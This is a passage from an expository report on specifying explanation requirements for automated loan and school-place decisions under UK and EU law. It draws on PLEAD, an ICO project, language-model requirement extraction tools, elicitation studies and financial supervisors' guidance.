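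Tsakalakis and colleagues recommend that the legal engineer have a legal background and a solid grasp of technology, though not necessarily a technical degree. They also recommend that the legal engineer report to a data governance officer whose role is more than advisory. This seems wise, because someone with authority will have to defend a requirement that delays a product.

The proposal is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The team based the job description on their experience of two small pilots, one with a credit agency and one with a council's admissions team. They did not compare the arrangement with a project in which a lawyer and an engineer simply met every week.

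Other experts add details that a lawyer would probably miss. Paragraph 2.32 does not mention what happens if parents accept the place on offer, but Southampton's admissions staff added a requirement to explain it. The resulting model letter tells Chris's parents that he will stay on the waiting list for their preferred school. Without that sentence, parents might turn down a place for fear of losing their position on the list. At a bank, a risk manager could explain why the threshold is 750, and complaints staff would know which letters people misunderstand.

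### The loan project with the Information Commissioner's Office

PLEAD followed a three-month project by computer scientists from King's College London, lawyers from the University of Southampton and regulators from the ICO. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes how the group worked out what a fictional lender would have to explain. The lender's model estimated the probability that a borrower would fail to repay. The lender automatically refused applications above 50% and approved those below 20%, and a loan officer decided the rest.

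The group started from questions people might ask, whereas PLEAD later started from legal provisions. In two workshops with ICO experts, they listed the questions someone might ask about a loan decision, given that person's rights under the GDPR and other laws such as the Equality Act 2010. They sorted the questions into categories and noted the audience and relevant legal obligations for each. They then drafted example answers and identified the data each answer would need. The process produced 13 categories, eight of which the group implemented in an online demonstrator.

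| Category | Question it answers | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Did the lender decide solely by automated means? | Yes |
| Data inclusion | What types of data did it use? | Yes |
| Data exclusion | What data did it ignore? | Yes |
| Data source | Where did it get the data? | Yes |
| Data accuracy | Are the data correct? | Yes |
| Data currency | Are the data up to date? | Yes |
| Performance | Is the system accurate enough? | Yes |
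| Responsibility | Who did what, and when? | Yes |
| Profile-related fairness | Did the lender treat people with similar profiles alike? | No |
| Discrimination-related fairness | Did a protected characteristic, such as gender, lead to the refusal? | No |
| Systemic discrimination or bias | Does the system repeatedly treat a group unfairly? | No |
| Process | How did the lender choose the threshold, for example? | No |
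| Ongoing monitoring | How often does the lender check all this? | No |

The group left out the three categories on fairness and bias because experts had not agreed on concrete definitions. The group could have supported process and monitoring, but the software had no record of human work such as choosing a threshold. A real lender could fix this by documenting those decisions. For fairness, it would first have to choose a definition and be ready to defend it.

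Some of the implemented explanations only partly answer their questions in the table. When an officer has reviewed an application, the demonstrator reports that the decision was not solely automated and identifies the officer and the documents used. As Huynh and colleagues acknowledge, the record does not show whether the officer's involvement was meaningful, and the UK test now depends on that. Similarly, the demonstrator can show that a piece of data never entered the model, but not whether data that did enter affected the result.

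None of the 13 categories covers why the lender refused the loan, which is a more surprising gap. The demonstrator did not explain how the model worked, so it would have struggled to give the reason. But Recital 71 refers to an explanation of the decision reached, and the reason is what Alex most wants to know. PLEAD's later list includes it. An expert who starts from people's questions should therefore check the resulting list against the legal text. The waiting-list example suggests that the reverse check is also needed when an expert starts from the text.

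### Marking rights and obligations in the text

Requirements engineers, who work out what software must do before anyone builds it, have a longer tradition of extracting duties from regulations. Accounts of it usually start with Travis Breaux and Annie Antón, who in 2006 published a method with Matthew Vail for extracting rights and obligations from regulations. According to *From Regulation to Requirements*, an analyst using Breaux and Antón's approach annotates the text with rights, obligations and constraints in a structured grammar, then rewrites the obligations as statements resembling software requirements. The work is largely manual and takes a lot of time.

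Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, continue this work with US state laws on data breaches. One of their examples is a Maryland provision that lets a company delay telling people about a breach. The table below breaks down that provision and, in the same way, the English rule on school places.

| Element | Maryland Code, § 14-3504(d)(1) | School Admissions Code, paragraph 2.32 |
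|---|---|---|
| Type of rule | Permission | Obligation |
| Actor | Not named; the company that owes the notice | The admission authority |
| Action | Delay the notice | Include "the reason why admission was refused" |
| Condition | A law enforcement agency finds that the notice would impede a criminal investigation or jeopardise security, or the company needs time to assess the breach, identify the people affected or restore the system | The authority is informing a parent that it has refused the child a place |
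| Exception | The whole provision is an exception to the duty to notify in subsections (b) and (c) | None in the paragraph |

The Maryland provision is written in the passive, so an analyst has to look elsewhere to find out who may delay the notification. Singhal and Breaux's version puts the grammatical subject, "the notification", in the field for the actor. The next paragraph of the statute requires the company to give notice as soon as reasonably practicable once the agency no longer objects. An analyst who extracted the permission without linking it to this duty could conclude that the company may wait indefinitely.

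In an explanation requirement, the actor is whoever owes the explanation, the condition is what triggers the duty to explain, and an exception is a case where the organisation may withhold or delay the explanation. The action is less helpful, because "the reason why admission was refused" is easy to mark in the text, but an engineer still doesn't know whether to include the distance to the school.

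Marking up obligations also misses some explanation requirements. *From Regulation to Requirements* points out that a clause can bind an organisation without requiring anything of its software, and that a clause with no word such as "must" can still imply a software requirement. The markup doesn't reveal implicit duties to explain either, such as the one under Article 5(2) of the GDPR. An expert who knows how the organisation works has to add these.

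### Where experts disagree

People can agree quite well on which clauses matter to software. In *From Regulation to Requirements*, six requirements engineers without formal legal training labelled the clauses of the GDPR and the AI Act by whether software had to do something to comply. On 50 clauses that all six labelled, their agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.76 when they judged whether requirements derived from the clauses were correct. These figures suggest that the engineers applied their shared guidelines consistently, though a lawyer might have read the clauses differently.

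Experts have more room to disagree about content. The Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, published an example credit explanation in which the lender assures applicants that it regularly tests its scoring methods for fairness. Tsakalakis and colleagues left this out of their model letter because it means little to applicants who cannot check it. Both positions are reasonable. A cautious compliance officer might keep the sentence because it appears in official guidance, but it would be more useful with the date and result of the latest test.

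Even a single team may sort the same material differently over time. The 2022 version of the PLEAD paper has one requirement for why the bank reached its decision and another for the rationale behind it, and the two are hard to tell apart. A later version uses almost the same model sentences but calls the requirements "reasons for the decision" and "key data points". It also classifies Southampton's addition about waiting lists as a secondary requirement, although a council's own choice better fits the team's definition of a tertiary one. That label could lead a later reader to think that official guidance requires the text. Recording the exact provision behind each requirement, or the name of the person who asked for it, would prevent this.

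### Extraction by language models

Since a large regulation contains hundreds of clauses, researchers have tried using language models for the first pass. In Singhal and Breaux's experiment, GPT-4o translated legal paragraphs into Python code with fields for the rule type, conditions, references and exceptions. One of the researchers had already spent two weeks translating 332 paragraphs from 13 state laws by hand. The model received the code structure and three similar paragraphs with their translations, then translated 182 paragraphs that the researchers had held back. A program compared each field with the manual version.

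GPT-4o's translations passed 89.4% of the tests, but a paragraph's translation is fully correct only if it passes all of its tests. About 40% of paragraphs were translated fully correctly on the first attempt. For 62.1%, at least one of three attempts was fully correct, though someone would still have to work out which one. The tests were strict about wording, so some of the failures may have been harmless.

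The model's errors were concentrated in the parts of the law that people also misread most easily. It identified defined terms almost perfectly, but when it recorded how one rule related to another, for example as an exception, it was right only about a third of the time. A wrong condition or exception in a list of explanation requirements could make a bank send letters to the wrong people or fail to send them to people entitled to them.

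XTRAREG, a system by Abualhaija and colleagues, has a narrower task, closer to credit explanations. It uses a language model and document retrieval to extract requirements from the GDPR's rights of access and data portability. The right of access includes Article 15(1)(h), the basis of the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet*. *From Regulation to Requirements* reports that 81.8% and 85.7% of XTRAREG's output for the two rights was correct when checked against 108 requirements that experts had extracted.

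*From Regulation to Requirements* covers whole regulations. Its tool, Reg2Req, uses GPT-5 to decide whether each clause requires something of software, then to derive the requirements and explain them in plain language. It produced 1,091 requirements from 398 clauses of the GDPR and 574 of the AI Act. In the first stage, it wrongly included 61 clauses from the GDPR and 113 from the AI Act. The published accuracy figures imply that it missed only about six relevant clauses in the GDPR and almost none in the AI Act. This is a good balance for a first draft, because an expert can delete an irrelevant requirement but may never notice a missing one.

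The derived requirements were less reliable. The six engineers rated their correctness at an average of 3.74 out of 5 for the GDPR and 3.54 for the AI Act. The lower scores were mainly for requirements derived from parts of the law that contained conditions or exceptions or granted a right. One requirement from Article 28(3) of the GDPR scored 1 because it stated only that the system must respect the conditions in paragraphs 2 and 4, without specifying those conditions. The model processes each clause separately, which makes this kind of error likely.

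The plain-language explanations scored above 4.9 for clarity. In a survey of 25 software and requirements engineers, the explanations significantly improved understanding of the requirements and confidence in acting on them, and all 25 would use Reg2Req as a starting point. This could help engineers who have no lawyer to ask. But the explanations scored higher for clarity than the requirements did for correctness, so an engineer could become more confident in a requirement that misreads the law. A legal engineer should review the requirements before engineers rely on them, starting with those that depend on exceptions and cross-references.

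GPT-4o and GPT-5 are no longer the strongest models. A current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still lack the material that Reg2Req leaves out. The tool removes recitals at the start, so the model never receives the words "an explanation of the decision reached" from Recital 71. It also works only from the text of the regulation, so a bank using it for the GDPR would still have to add the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment and the official guidance.

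## Business needs and what users want to know

Organisations also want explanations that no law or guidance requires. A bank might want its support staff to be able to explain a refused loan to a customer who calls, or its risk committee to understand a model before approving it. These are tertiary requirements. A tool that works from legislation cannot find them, so the domain expert has to ask the people who handle the decisions and the people who receive them.

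### Calls after offer day

Parents in the UK make over a million applications for school places each year, and on national offer day local authorities send letters telling families which school their child will attend. According to Huynh and colleagues, the letters contain little about the child's own circumstances. Parents whose child is not offered their first choice want to know why, so the authorities receive many calls and enquiries.

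Even where a short, general reason would satisfy the law, a more detailed letter benefits the authority because parents have less need to phone. For example, the letter could state that the last child admitted on distance lived 800 metres from the school and that the family's home is 1,100 metres away.

Some parents will call anyway, and whoever answers needs the same facts, so Huynh and colleagues' software can word an explanation for the applicant or for staff. In the credit scenario, "your credit score" becomes "the borrower's credit score" on the support team's screen. Both versions come from the same record, so the applicant and the call handler should see the same reasons. For school places, the team reused the two versions and mainly changed "borrower" to "guardian" and "the bank" to "the school". A real call handler would probably also need other information, such as the child's position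 on the waiting list.

The business case is plausible, especially because the school explanations took only about two hours of engineering per sentence. But the team simulated the allocations, so the fall in calls is a prediction. An authority could test it by sending the detailed letter to half the families and comparing the number of calls from each half.

Banks have a similar choice. Tsakalakis and colleagues distinguish proactive explanations, which go out with the decision, from reactive ones, which someone has to request. In their reactive example, a customer with an unexpectedly low credit score contacts support, and the agent has to give the reasons. If the bank knows what customers are likely to ask, it can send those reasons with the score so that the customer doesn't need to contact support.

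### Explanations as internal controls

A control is a measure that helps an organisation keep a process within its rules. *The dual function of explanations* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues) describes three kinds. Preventive controls aim to stop problems from occurring, detective controls find them while the process is running, and corrective controls reduce the damage afterwards.

They treat explanations mainly as detective controls. A refusal letter is an external control because Alex can use it to spot a wrong payment record. An explanation written for the bank's staff is an internal control, and it can reveal a problem even if no applicant complains.

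For example, the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to store it no longer than necessary. The bank's software could generate a note on each decision that lists each record used, with its source, date, purpose and retention period. The data governance team would detect a breach if a note showed that Alex's score drew on a payment record the bank should already have deleted. A similar note could show whether the website displayed the privacy notice before Alex applied.

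An explanation can also be part of a corrective control. Suppose the bank finds that the credit agency attached a stranger's late payments to Alex's file. The bank gets the file corrected, scores the application again and sends a second letter. The letter states which records were wrong, whether the decision has changed and whom to contact about any loss. Without this letter, Alex might accept a more expensive loan elsewhere or wait months before applying again.

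In both examples someone has to act on the explanation. If a bank generates thousands of notes a day and files them unread, they are useful to an auditor, but nobody detects problems from them. The requirement should therefore specify who receives the explanation and what triggers it, such as an alert to the data governance team whenever a record is past its retention date.

Even then, the notes will not cover every aspect of fairness. Tsakalakis and colleagues point out that fairness partly involves weighing the effects of processing against what people would reasonably expect.

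### Lists of questions

An expert can start from the questions people might ask, as in the loan project with the ICO. Four common types of question are "why", "why not", "what if" and "how". The table applies them to a decision about a school place.

| Type | What a parent might ask | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did my child get this school? | The parents' order of preference and the criterion the child met |
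| Why not | Why not our first choice? | The child's distance and that of the last child admitted |
| What if | What if we turn this place down? | The authority's rules on waiting lists and other offers |
| How | How did you measure the distance? | The measuring method and the address used |

The question types are useful because they require different data. The child's own record may be enough to answer "why", but answering "why not" also requires the cut-off at another school. The answer to "what if" may be in a policy document that the allocation software never uses.

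The questions also depend on who is asking. *The dual function of explanations* includes a sample refusal letter that gives the applicant's credit score, 350, and describes it as a high risk. The bank offers to reconsider when the applicant's "financial picture changes". The letter answers hardly any of the other questions people might ask about the decision. The applicant might want to know whether the score was the only reason, what would reduce the risk, whether a person reviewed the application and whom to contact. An auditor might ask how the credit agency calculated the score, what checks it made and what percentage of similar applications the bank rejected. A supervisory authority might ask whether any human review was meaningful and whether the applicant had a chance to contest the decision.

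Such lists are a good start, but experts can write them without speaking to any applicants. People asked directly whether they want an explanation tend to say yes because they see no disadvantage, which *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) describes as a "why-not mentality". Yet unnecessary explanations can make software harder to use and more mentally demanding. Asking a call handler about the last question they couldn't answer is probably better than asking whether more explanation would be welcome.

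### Interviews, focus groups and surveys

Klünder compared three ways of finding out what users want explained: two focus groups of six people, 18 individual interviews, and an online survey with 188 usable responses. The participants worked at a large German IT consulting company and used its web-based personnel management software.

The study also tested a taxonomy of things that users may want explained. Its categories included the system's behaviour, how to interact with it, the user interface, privacy and security, and knowledge of the subject area. One focus group and nine interviewees saw the taxonomy before naming any needs. The other focus group, the other nine interviewees and all survey respondents first answered freely, then saw the taxonomy and could add more.

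The table gives the results. For people who saw the taxonomy late, the second row includes the needs from the first. Person-hours include both the moderator's and the participants' time.

| Method | Taxonomy | People | Needs named | Distinct needs | Distinct needs per person | Distinct needs per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | From the start | 6 | 27 | 23 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
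| Focus group | Before seeing it | 6 | 20 | 19 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Same group | After seeing it | 6 | 28 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Interviews | From the start | 9 | 109 | 105 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| Interviews | Before seeing it | 9 | 103 | 96 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Same interviewees | After seeing it | 9 | 147 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Survey | Before seeing it | 188 | 409 | 327 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Same respondents | After seeing it | 188 | 471 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

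Interviews produced the most distinct needs per person and per hour. The survey produced the most overall, but about 23% of the needs its respondents named were repeats, compared with about 10% in the interviews with a late taxonomy. The repeats were still useful because they showed how widespread a need was, which nine interviews could not have done. Respondents named one need 17 times, which is a good reason to deal with it early.

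In the interviews, people who saw the taxonomy late named 133 distinct needs, compared with 105 for those who saw it at the start. In the focus groups, the counts were 27 and 23. Klünder suggests that seeing the categories early may limit what people think of. The late group also had two rounds of questions, which would tend to produce more answers, but it still named slightly more needs per hour.

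The late group's needs were also more varied in some respects. For instance, its interviewees named 16 needs related to missing features, while those who saw the taxonomy first named seven. But the late group named no privacy or security needs until it saw the taxonomy, and then named three, as many as the group that had it from the start. For a subject that people rarely raise on their own, seeing a checklist at all seems to matter more than seeing it early.

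The methods also uncovered different needs. Of the 133 distinct needs found in the interviews that introduced the taxonomy late, 105 came up in neither the survey nor the focus group. Klünder therefore recommends combining interviews with a survey, and asking open questions before introducing categories.

The exact figures are uncertain. Klünder ran no tests of statistical significance, and with nine interviewees in each group, a few talkative people could account for much of the difference. There was only one focus group for each use of the taxonomy, and the members of one group knew each other well. One engineer sorted the needs into categories, consulting a colleague in doubtful cases, and nobody measured how often two people would sort them the same way.

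The survey's hourly rate is inflated because the person-hours cover only the 188 responses that Klünder kept. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished it, and Klünder discarded 89 of those responses as irrelevant or nonsensical. The person-hours also leave out the work of designing the survey and sorting the answers.

Explanation requirements depend most on the setting. Employees who use personnel software every day are in a different position from someone who has just lost a school place, and a count of needs doesn't show which ones an explanation must meet so that people can appeal. An admissions team could still follow the same sequence. It might interview a few call handlers and parents with open questions, then use the six types of explanation in the ICO and Turing guidance as a checklist, and finally run a short survey to find out which questions are common.

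### What banks, insurers and supervisors ask for

Financial firms want explanations partly because their supervisors do. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviews this demand for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It cites a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, a trade association, and the consultancy EY. The survey found that explainability was the main AI issue financial institutions raised with their supervisors.

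Pérez-Cruz and colleagues examined guidelines on model risk, the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model, from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mention explainability by name, but most require it in practice. Boards and senior managers need to understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document a model's theory, assumptions and limitations, and validators who did not build the model have to judge whether it is sound. An American guideline, since replaced, also expected business units that used a model to be able to question its assumptions when the results made no sense. A domain expert can treat each of these needs as a separate explanation requirement with its own recipient.

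In 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors advised supervisors to require meaningful explanations of AI outputs, particularly those that affect consumers or an insurer's solvency. Under this guidance, auditors and supervisors should get more technical detail than policyholders. An insurer that cannot explain a complex system well enough could use a simpler model or add safeguards such as human oversight.

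A sample explanation for a motor policy in the association's paper attributes 40% of the premium to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location. A driver learns which factors mattered most, but not which accidents or convictions the insurer counted.

Most of this demand concerns the firm's own understanding of its models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the model risk guidelines do not explicitly cover responsibilities to affected customers, and that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences. A bank could meet its supervisor's model risk guidelines and still have no adequate letter to send Alex.

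British firms seem to want help applying the existing rules more than they want new ones. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes meetings that the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, held with the industry in late 2025. Participants saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. In similar sessions, chief risk officers discussed how to apply the model risk principles, including those on explainability and data quality.

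Bought-in systems make this harder. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they assessed themselves, so their true understanding may be lower.

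Supervisors differ on what a firm should do about a model it cannot fully examine. The Japanese guideline allows validation based on the best available information. The Emirati guideline treats a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. A British bank could adopt the stricter rule as internal policy, creating a tertiary requirement that exceeds its own supervisor's demands. The survey's figures suggest that most British firms would struggle to meet it.

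Executives value explanations, but many would consider giving up some transparency for better results. In a survey that IBM commissioned in 2019, 83% of 4,514 senior business decision-makers agreed that being able to explain how AI reached a decision was important. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports on a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, conducted in June and July 2026. In that survey, 63% said they would consider less transparent AI if it performed better, while only 18% said their banks had fully operational governance processes for AI models. The sponsors, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI software, and executives who would consider less transparent AI might not choose it.

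Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also accept that supervisors may need to allow complex models that are harder to explain but perform better, as long as firms manage the risks. This is sensible for a model that forecasts demand for cash. A bank has less freedom in lending, because the applicant's right to an explanation does not depend on the model's accuracy.

### When business aims conflict with the affected person's

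If a council wants its letter to reduce calls from parents, the requirement should include another measure, such as whether parents who read the letter can say why the school refused their child and how to appeal. A letter that answers parents' questions might reduce calls, but so might one that prints the telephone number in small type or gives the impression that an appeal is hopeless.

Persuasion creates a similar conflict. Tsakalakis and colleagues' classification allows an explanation to have several goals. These include contesting a decision and persuasiveness, which they define as encouraging people to try a feature or option. A bank might use Alex's refusal letter to promote a more expensive loan secured on a home. Some applicants would welcome the offer, but it could distract from the paragraph about asking for a review. An explanation that aims to increase trust is also risky if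 it is wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that misleading explanations can seem plausible, and cite research in which people manipulated opaque models to produce them.

Banks and their suppliers also want to keep some information secret. Apart from the legal question of how far trade secrets are protected, there is a practical risk that organisations will label too much information as confidential. Tsakalakis and colleagues allow the minimum content of an explanation to vary with its confidentiality. That works well for model weights, which Alex hardly needs. But if someone marks the payment records as confidential too, the letter loses its most useful part, and an engineer who sees only the label will not know that anything is missing.

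A common argument for saying less is that people will game the system. A lender may worry that applicants who know what raises their score will change their answers without becoming more likely to repay. This worry is reasonable for figures that applicants supply and the lender does not verify, such as monthly spending. It is much weaker for late payments, since applicants cannot edit the agency's records and the obvious way to improve them is to pay on time. Schools publish their admission criteria, so parents with a reason to give a false address already know that distance matters. Leaving the measured distance out of the refusal letter would mainly hurt honest parents who want to check it.

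An expert can make these conflicts visible in the list of requirements. Tsakalakis and colleagues' classification already records an explanation's goals, its confidentiality and whether it is mandatory or discretionary. Advice on how to challenge a decision may be mandatory, while an advertisement is always discretionary, so the advice should take precedence if they compete for space. The classification has no field for the conflict itself, but an expert could add one, with entries like these:

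| What the organisation wants | What the affected person needs | Decision to record |
|---|---|---|
| To offer Alex a secured loan | To notice the right to a review | The letter covers the review; any offer goes in a separate message |
| To keep the model's weights secret | To know which payments counted | The letter identifies the payments and omits the weights |
| To stop applicants from understating their spending | To know that spending counted against them | The letter gives the spending figure used but not the cut-off |
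| To receive fewer calls about school places | To understand the refusal and the right of appeal | The council tests understanding as well as counting calls |

Each entry should also record who approved the decision, why, and when it will be reviewed. If the bank starts to verify spending, for example, it may no longer have grounds to withhold the cut-off. Managers have an incentive to leave the reason blank, because a written reason could be uncomfortable for the bank if a regulator later finds it inadequate. Whoever approves the specification should therefore refuse to sign it until the managers have filled in the reason.

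## Writing the specification, with a loan decision worked through

A list of requirements identifies what to explain, but engineers need more detail about each one before they can build anything. In the PLEAD taxonomy, the domain expert provides this detail by filling in nine fields, called dimensions, for each requirement. The expert then writes an exemplar narrative, a model text that shows engineers what the finished explanation should contain.

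### The nine fields of the form

| Dimension | Choice the expert has to make |
|---|---|
| Source | Does the requirement come from law (explicitly or implicitly), from guidance or from the organisation itself? |
| Perspective | Does the explanation come before or after the event it explains? |
| Autonomy | Does the organisation send it unprompted, or only when someone asks? |
| Trigger | What sets it off: a person's action, the processing of data or a decision? |
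| Content | What must it contain at a minimum? Does it include identifiable data? May outsiders see it? |
| Scope | Does the same text suit every case (universal) or only this one (local)? |
| Explainability goal | What should the recipient be able to understand or do? |
| Intended recipient | Who is it for, inside or outside the organisation? |
| Priority | Is it mandatory or discretionary? |

Perspective limits how specific an explanation can be. Before the decision, the bank can only tell Alex what kinds of data it will use and what the consequences may be. Afterwards, it can identify the payments that affected the decision.

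The engineer can see from the scope what the software has to look up. The contact details of the Office of the Schools Adjudicator are the same in every school letter, so someone can type them once, but the admission criteria of the schools a family applied to differ between letters, so the software has to look them up.

The content field also affects how the organisation handles the explanation. If an explanation lists the places someone has been, instead of just naming the category "location data", it contains identifiable data and data protection law applies to it. The bank therefore has to protect Alex's refusal letter as carefully as the file the letter is based on.

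The explainability goal has by far the most options. The 2022 taxonomy lists 11 goals for understanding, such as accuracy and transparency, and 12 for action, such as correcting data or requesting human intervention. The choice matters most when someone tests the explanation. If the expert enters only "transparency", a tester will check whether Alex understood the refusal, but not whether Alex could contest it.

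The form's fields depend on each other. If the bank sends an explanation only on request, the trigger is normally an action. If an explanation contains confidential content, someone must remove or obscure that content before the explanation goes to an applicant. An expert can therefore catch some mistakes by checking the form for contradictions before an engineer writes any code.

These names come from the 2022 taxonomy. *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2024) keeps all nine dimensions but renames perspective "timing" and priority "criticality". It also cuts the goals from 23 to 18 and replaces "discretionary" with "recommended". "Aggregated values", the opposite of identifiable data, becomes "non-directly identifying". The new term seems to cover more, since a record can lack a name and still point to one person. An organisation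 that adopts the form should note which version it uses.

The team built the taxonomy using a method for developing classifications that Robert Nickerson and colleagues published in 2013. They collected the rules that applied to two use cases, loan applications and school places. They labelled the information those rules required and grouped the labels into dimensions. Then they compared the result with the characteristics of explanations discussed in the research literature and reorganised the taxonomy.

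Under the method, a team can stop when a round of work adds, merges or splits no dimensions. The scheme is then stable for the cases examined, but a third case, such as a hospital waiting list, might need a field that loans and schools did not, which is why Tsakalakis and colleagues describe the scheme as open.

### Setting the minimum content

Almost every field offers a list of options, but the expert has to write the minimum content from scratch, because the information an explanation needs depends on the requirement behind it. Engineers rely on this field more than any other, since it determines which records their software has to retrieve. Tsakalakis and colleagues advise the expert to analyse the legal requirement carefully, then check the result against what the system can technically do.

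The 2022 taxonomy gives one example of a completed box, for a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The example lists six items from ICO guidance that the explanation must contain. The table compares them with a later edition of that guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022), and with Alex's case.

| Item in the taxonomy's list | What the ICO guidance asks for | Who gets it in Alex's case |
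|---|---|---|
| The information taken into account | A description of the types of information and why they are relevant | Alex |
| The rationale | A simple explanation | Alex |
| Key decision points | An audit trail that shows them | Bank staff |
| Alternatives and why they were not preferred | An organisation that understands why it did not prefer them | Bank staff |
| How to ask for a review | An explanation, ideally given with the decision | Alex |
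| How to appeal, and on what grounds | A process for appeals, with grounds | Alex, though the letter mentions only incorrect data as a ground |

The list goes further than the guidance on two items, key decision points and alternatives. The ICO wants organisations to record the decision points and understand the alternatives, but it does not clearly ask them to tell the applicant about either. In the taxonomy's examples, both go to staff. An engineer working from the list would put all six items in Alex's letter, while one working from the examples would include only the other four.

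Copying the sample refusal in the regulator's guidance would have produced a worse letter. The sample tells applicants that an automated scoring system made the decision, what information it used and how to appeal. It has no space for a reason, although just before it the guidance requires "a simple explanation for the rationale behind the decision". One sentence in Alex's letter, about the automated scoring system, closely resembles the sample.

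*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO's newer draft on automated decision-making (ADM), is more specific. It lists four details a person might need before they can challenge a loan decision: what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and what risk factors it identified. Organisations must give information about the actual outcome, and cannot simply repeat their privacy notice. They should also state whether data from another organisation influenced the decision.

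The draft still discusses key decision points and alternatives under audit trails, but it adds that these details "allow people to understand and, if necessary, challenge the decision", which gives an expert better grounds for including them in the letter. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is keeping the older edition available until it finalises the draft, so an expert who takes minimum content from the draft should label it as draft content and plan to check it against the final version.

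The form has no field for a maximum amount of detail. Tsakalakis and colleagues cite Wolter Pieters's argument that an explanation can fail from too little detail but also from too much, because the recipient can no longer follow it. An expert can set a limit through the exemplar narrative, for instance by keeping the letter to one page and linking to the full records.

### From Article 22 to 19 requirements

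The table groups the 19 requirements for Article 22 by the five duties they come from, with the last three duties in one row, and gives the recipient listed in the 2022 taxonomy.

| Duty | Requirements for the applicant | Requirements for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people about the automated decision-making | That it exists; meaningful information about the logic; the types of information used; why they are relevant; the significance of the consequences; the likely impact; that the decision is solely automated | None |
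| Explain the decision reached | The explanation of the decision; how the bank reached it; why the bank reached it; the rationale behind it | Key decision points; verification of the results; business rules applied; alternatives |
| Let people express a view, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision | How to exercise these rights; how to request a review; the response to that request | That the reviewer is qualified and authorised |

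Fourteen requirements are for the applicant and five are for staff. Half of the requirements under the duty to explain the decision are for staff, so a bank that measured progress by the number of completed forms could do well while its letters to applicants still contained little explanation.

The total of 19 has no legal significance. It depends on how finely the expert divides the guidance. The 2024 version keeps the five duties but gives no total, and its table has 17 rows.

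A British bank would now list Article 22C as the source for what it tells people after a decision, while Articles 13 and 14 still cover the general information it gives in advance. Article 22D, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also inserted into UK law, lets the government add safeguards by regulation, or specify how and when organisations must provide the existing ones. An expert who lists Article 22C should also watch for regulations made under Article 22D.

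Erskine-Fox points out that the new articles do not apply retroactively. Alex's fictional records date from 2020 and 2021, so the old Article 22 would still govern that refusal.

### Four requirements for Alex

The table shows how four of the 19 requirements go from the official wording to a completed form. The entries for source, minimum content, goal and recipient come from the 2022 taxonomy, and the others follow from how the bank uses each explanation in the example.

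| Field | Existence of automated decision-making | Rationale | How to exercise rights | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official words | "the existence of automated decision-making" (GDPR) | "a simple explanation for the rationale" (ICO) | "to contest the decision" (GDPR) | "why these were not preferred" (ICO) |
| Source | Primary, implicit | Secondary | Primary, implicit | Secondary |
| Perspective | Before the decision | After | After | After |
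| Autonomy | Proactive | Proactive | Proactive | Proactive |
| Trigger | Loan application | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Minimum content | The logic and significance of the decision | Business rules; purposes of processing | The rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge | Other possible decisions; their drawbacks, or the benefits of the one chosen |
| Sensitivity and confidentiality | Aggregated; disclosable | Identifiable; disclosable | Identifiable; disclosable | Identifiable; confidential |
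| Scope | Universal | Local | Universal, apart from the reference number | Local |
| Goals | Information, transparency, fairness | Information, accuracy, transparency, trust | Information, making a complaint, contesting a decision, human intervention | Accuracy, trust, modifying a behaviour, scrutability |
| Recipient | Applicant | Applicant | Applicant | Administrators, business analysts |
| Priority | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Discretionary |

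**Existence of automated decision-making.** In the finished sentence, the bank tells every applicant that "the Bank uses a solely automated system" to process applications quickly and accurately. This is false for some of them, because the bank passes borderline applications to a credit officer. It would be more accurate to say that software decides clear cases and a credit officer decides the rest. The sentence in the taxonomy's machine-readable copy of this form refers only to "an automated system", omitting "solely", the word on which Article 22 depends. The finished sentence also omits the logic and significance that the form lists as minimum content, but other sentences in the same notice cover them.

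**Rationale.** The form calls for business rules and the purposes of processing. The finished text instead identifies three late payments by record number and adds that the loan would harm Alex's finances. The payments are more useful to Alex than a business rule, but the taxonomy lists "key data values" only as content for staff. The closest entry for applicants is "which data were necessary", which an engineer could satisfy by writing "your credit history". The most useful part of Alex's letter therefore depends on what the writer of the exemplar narrative chose to include.

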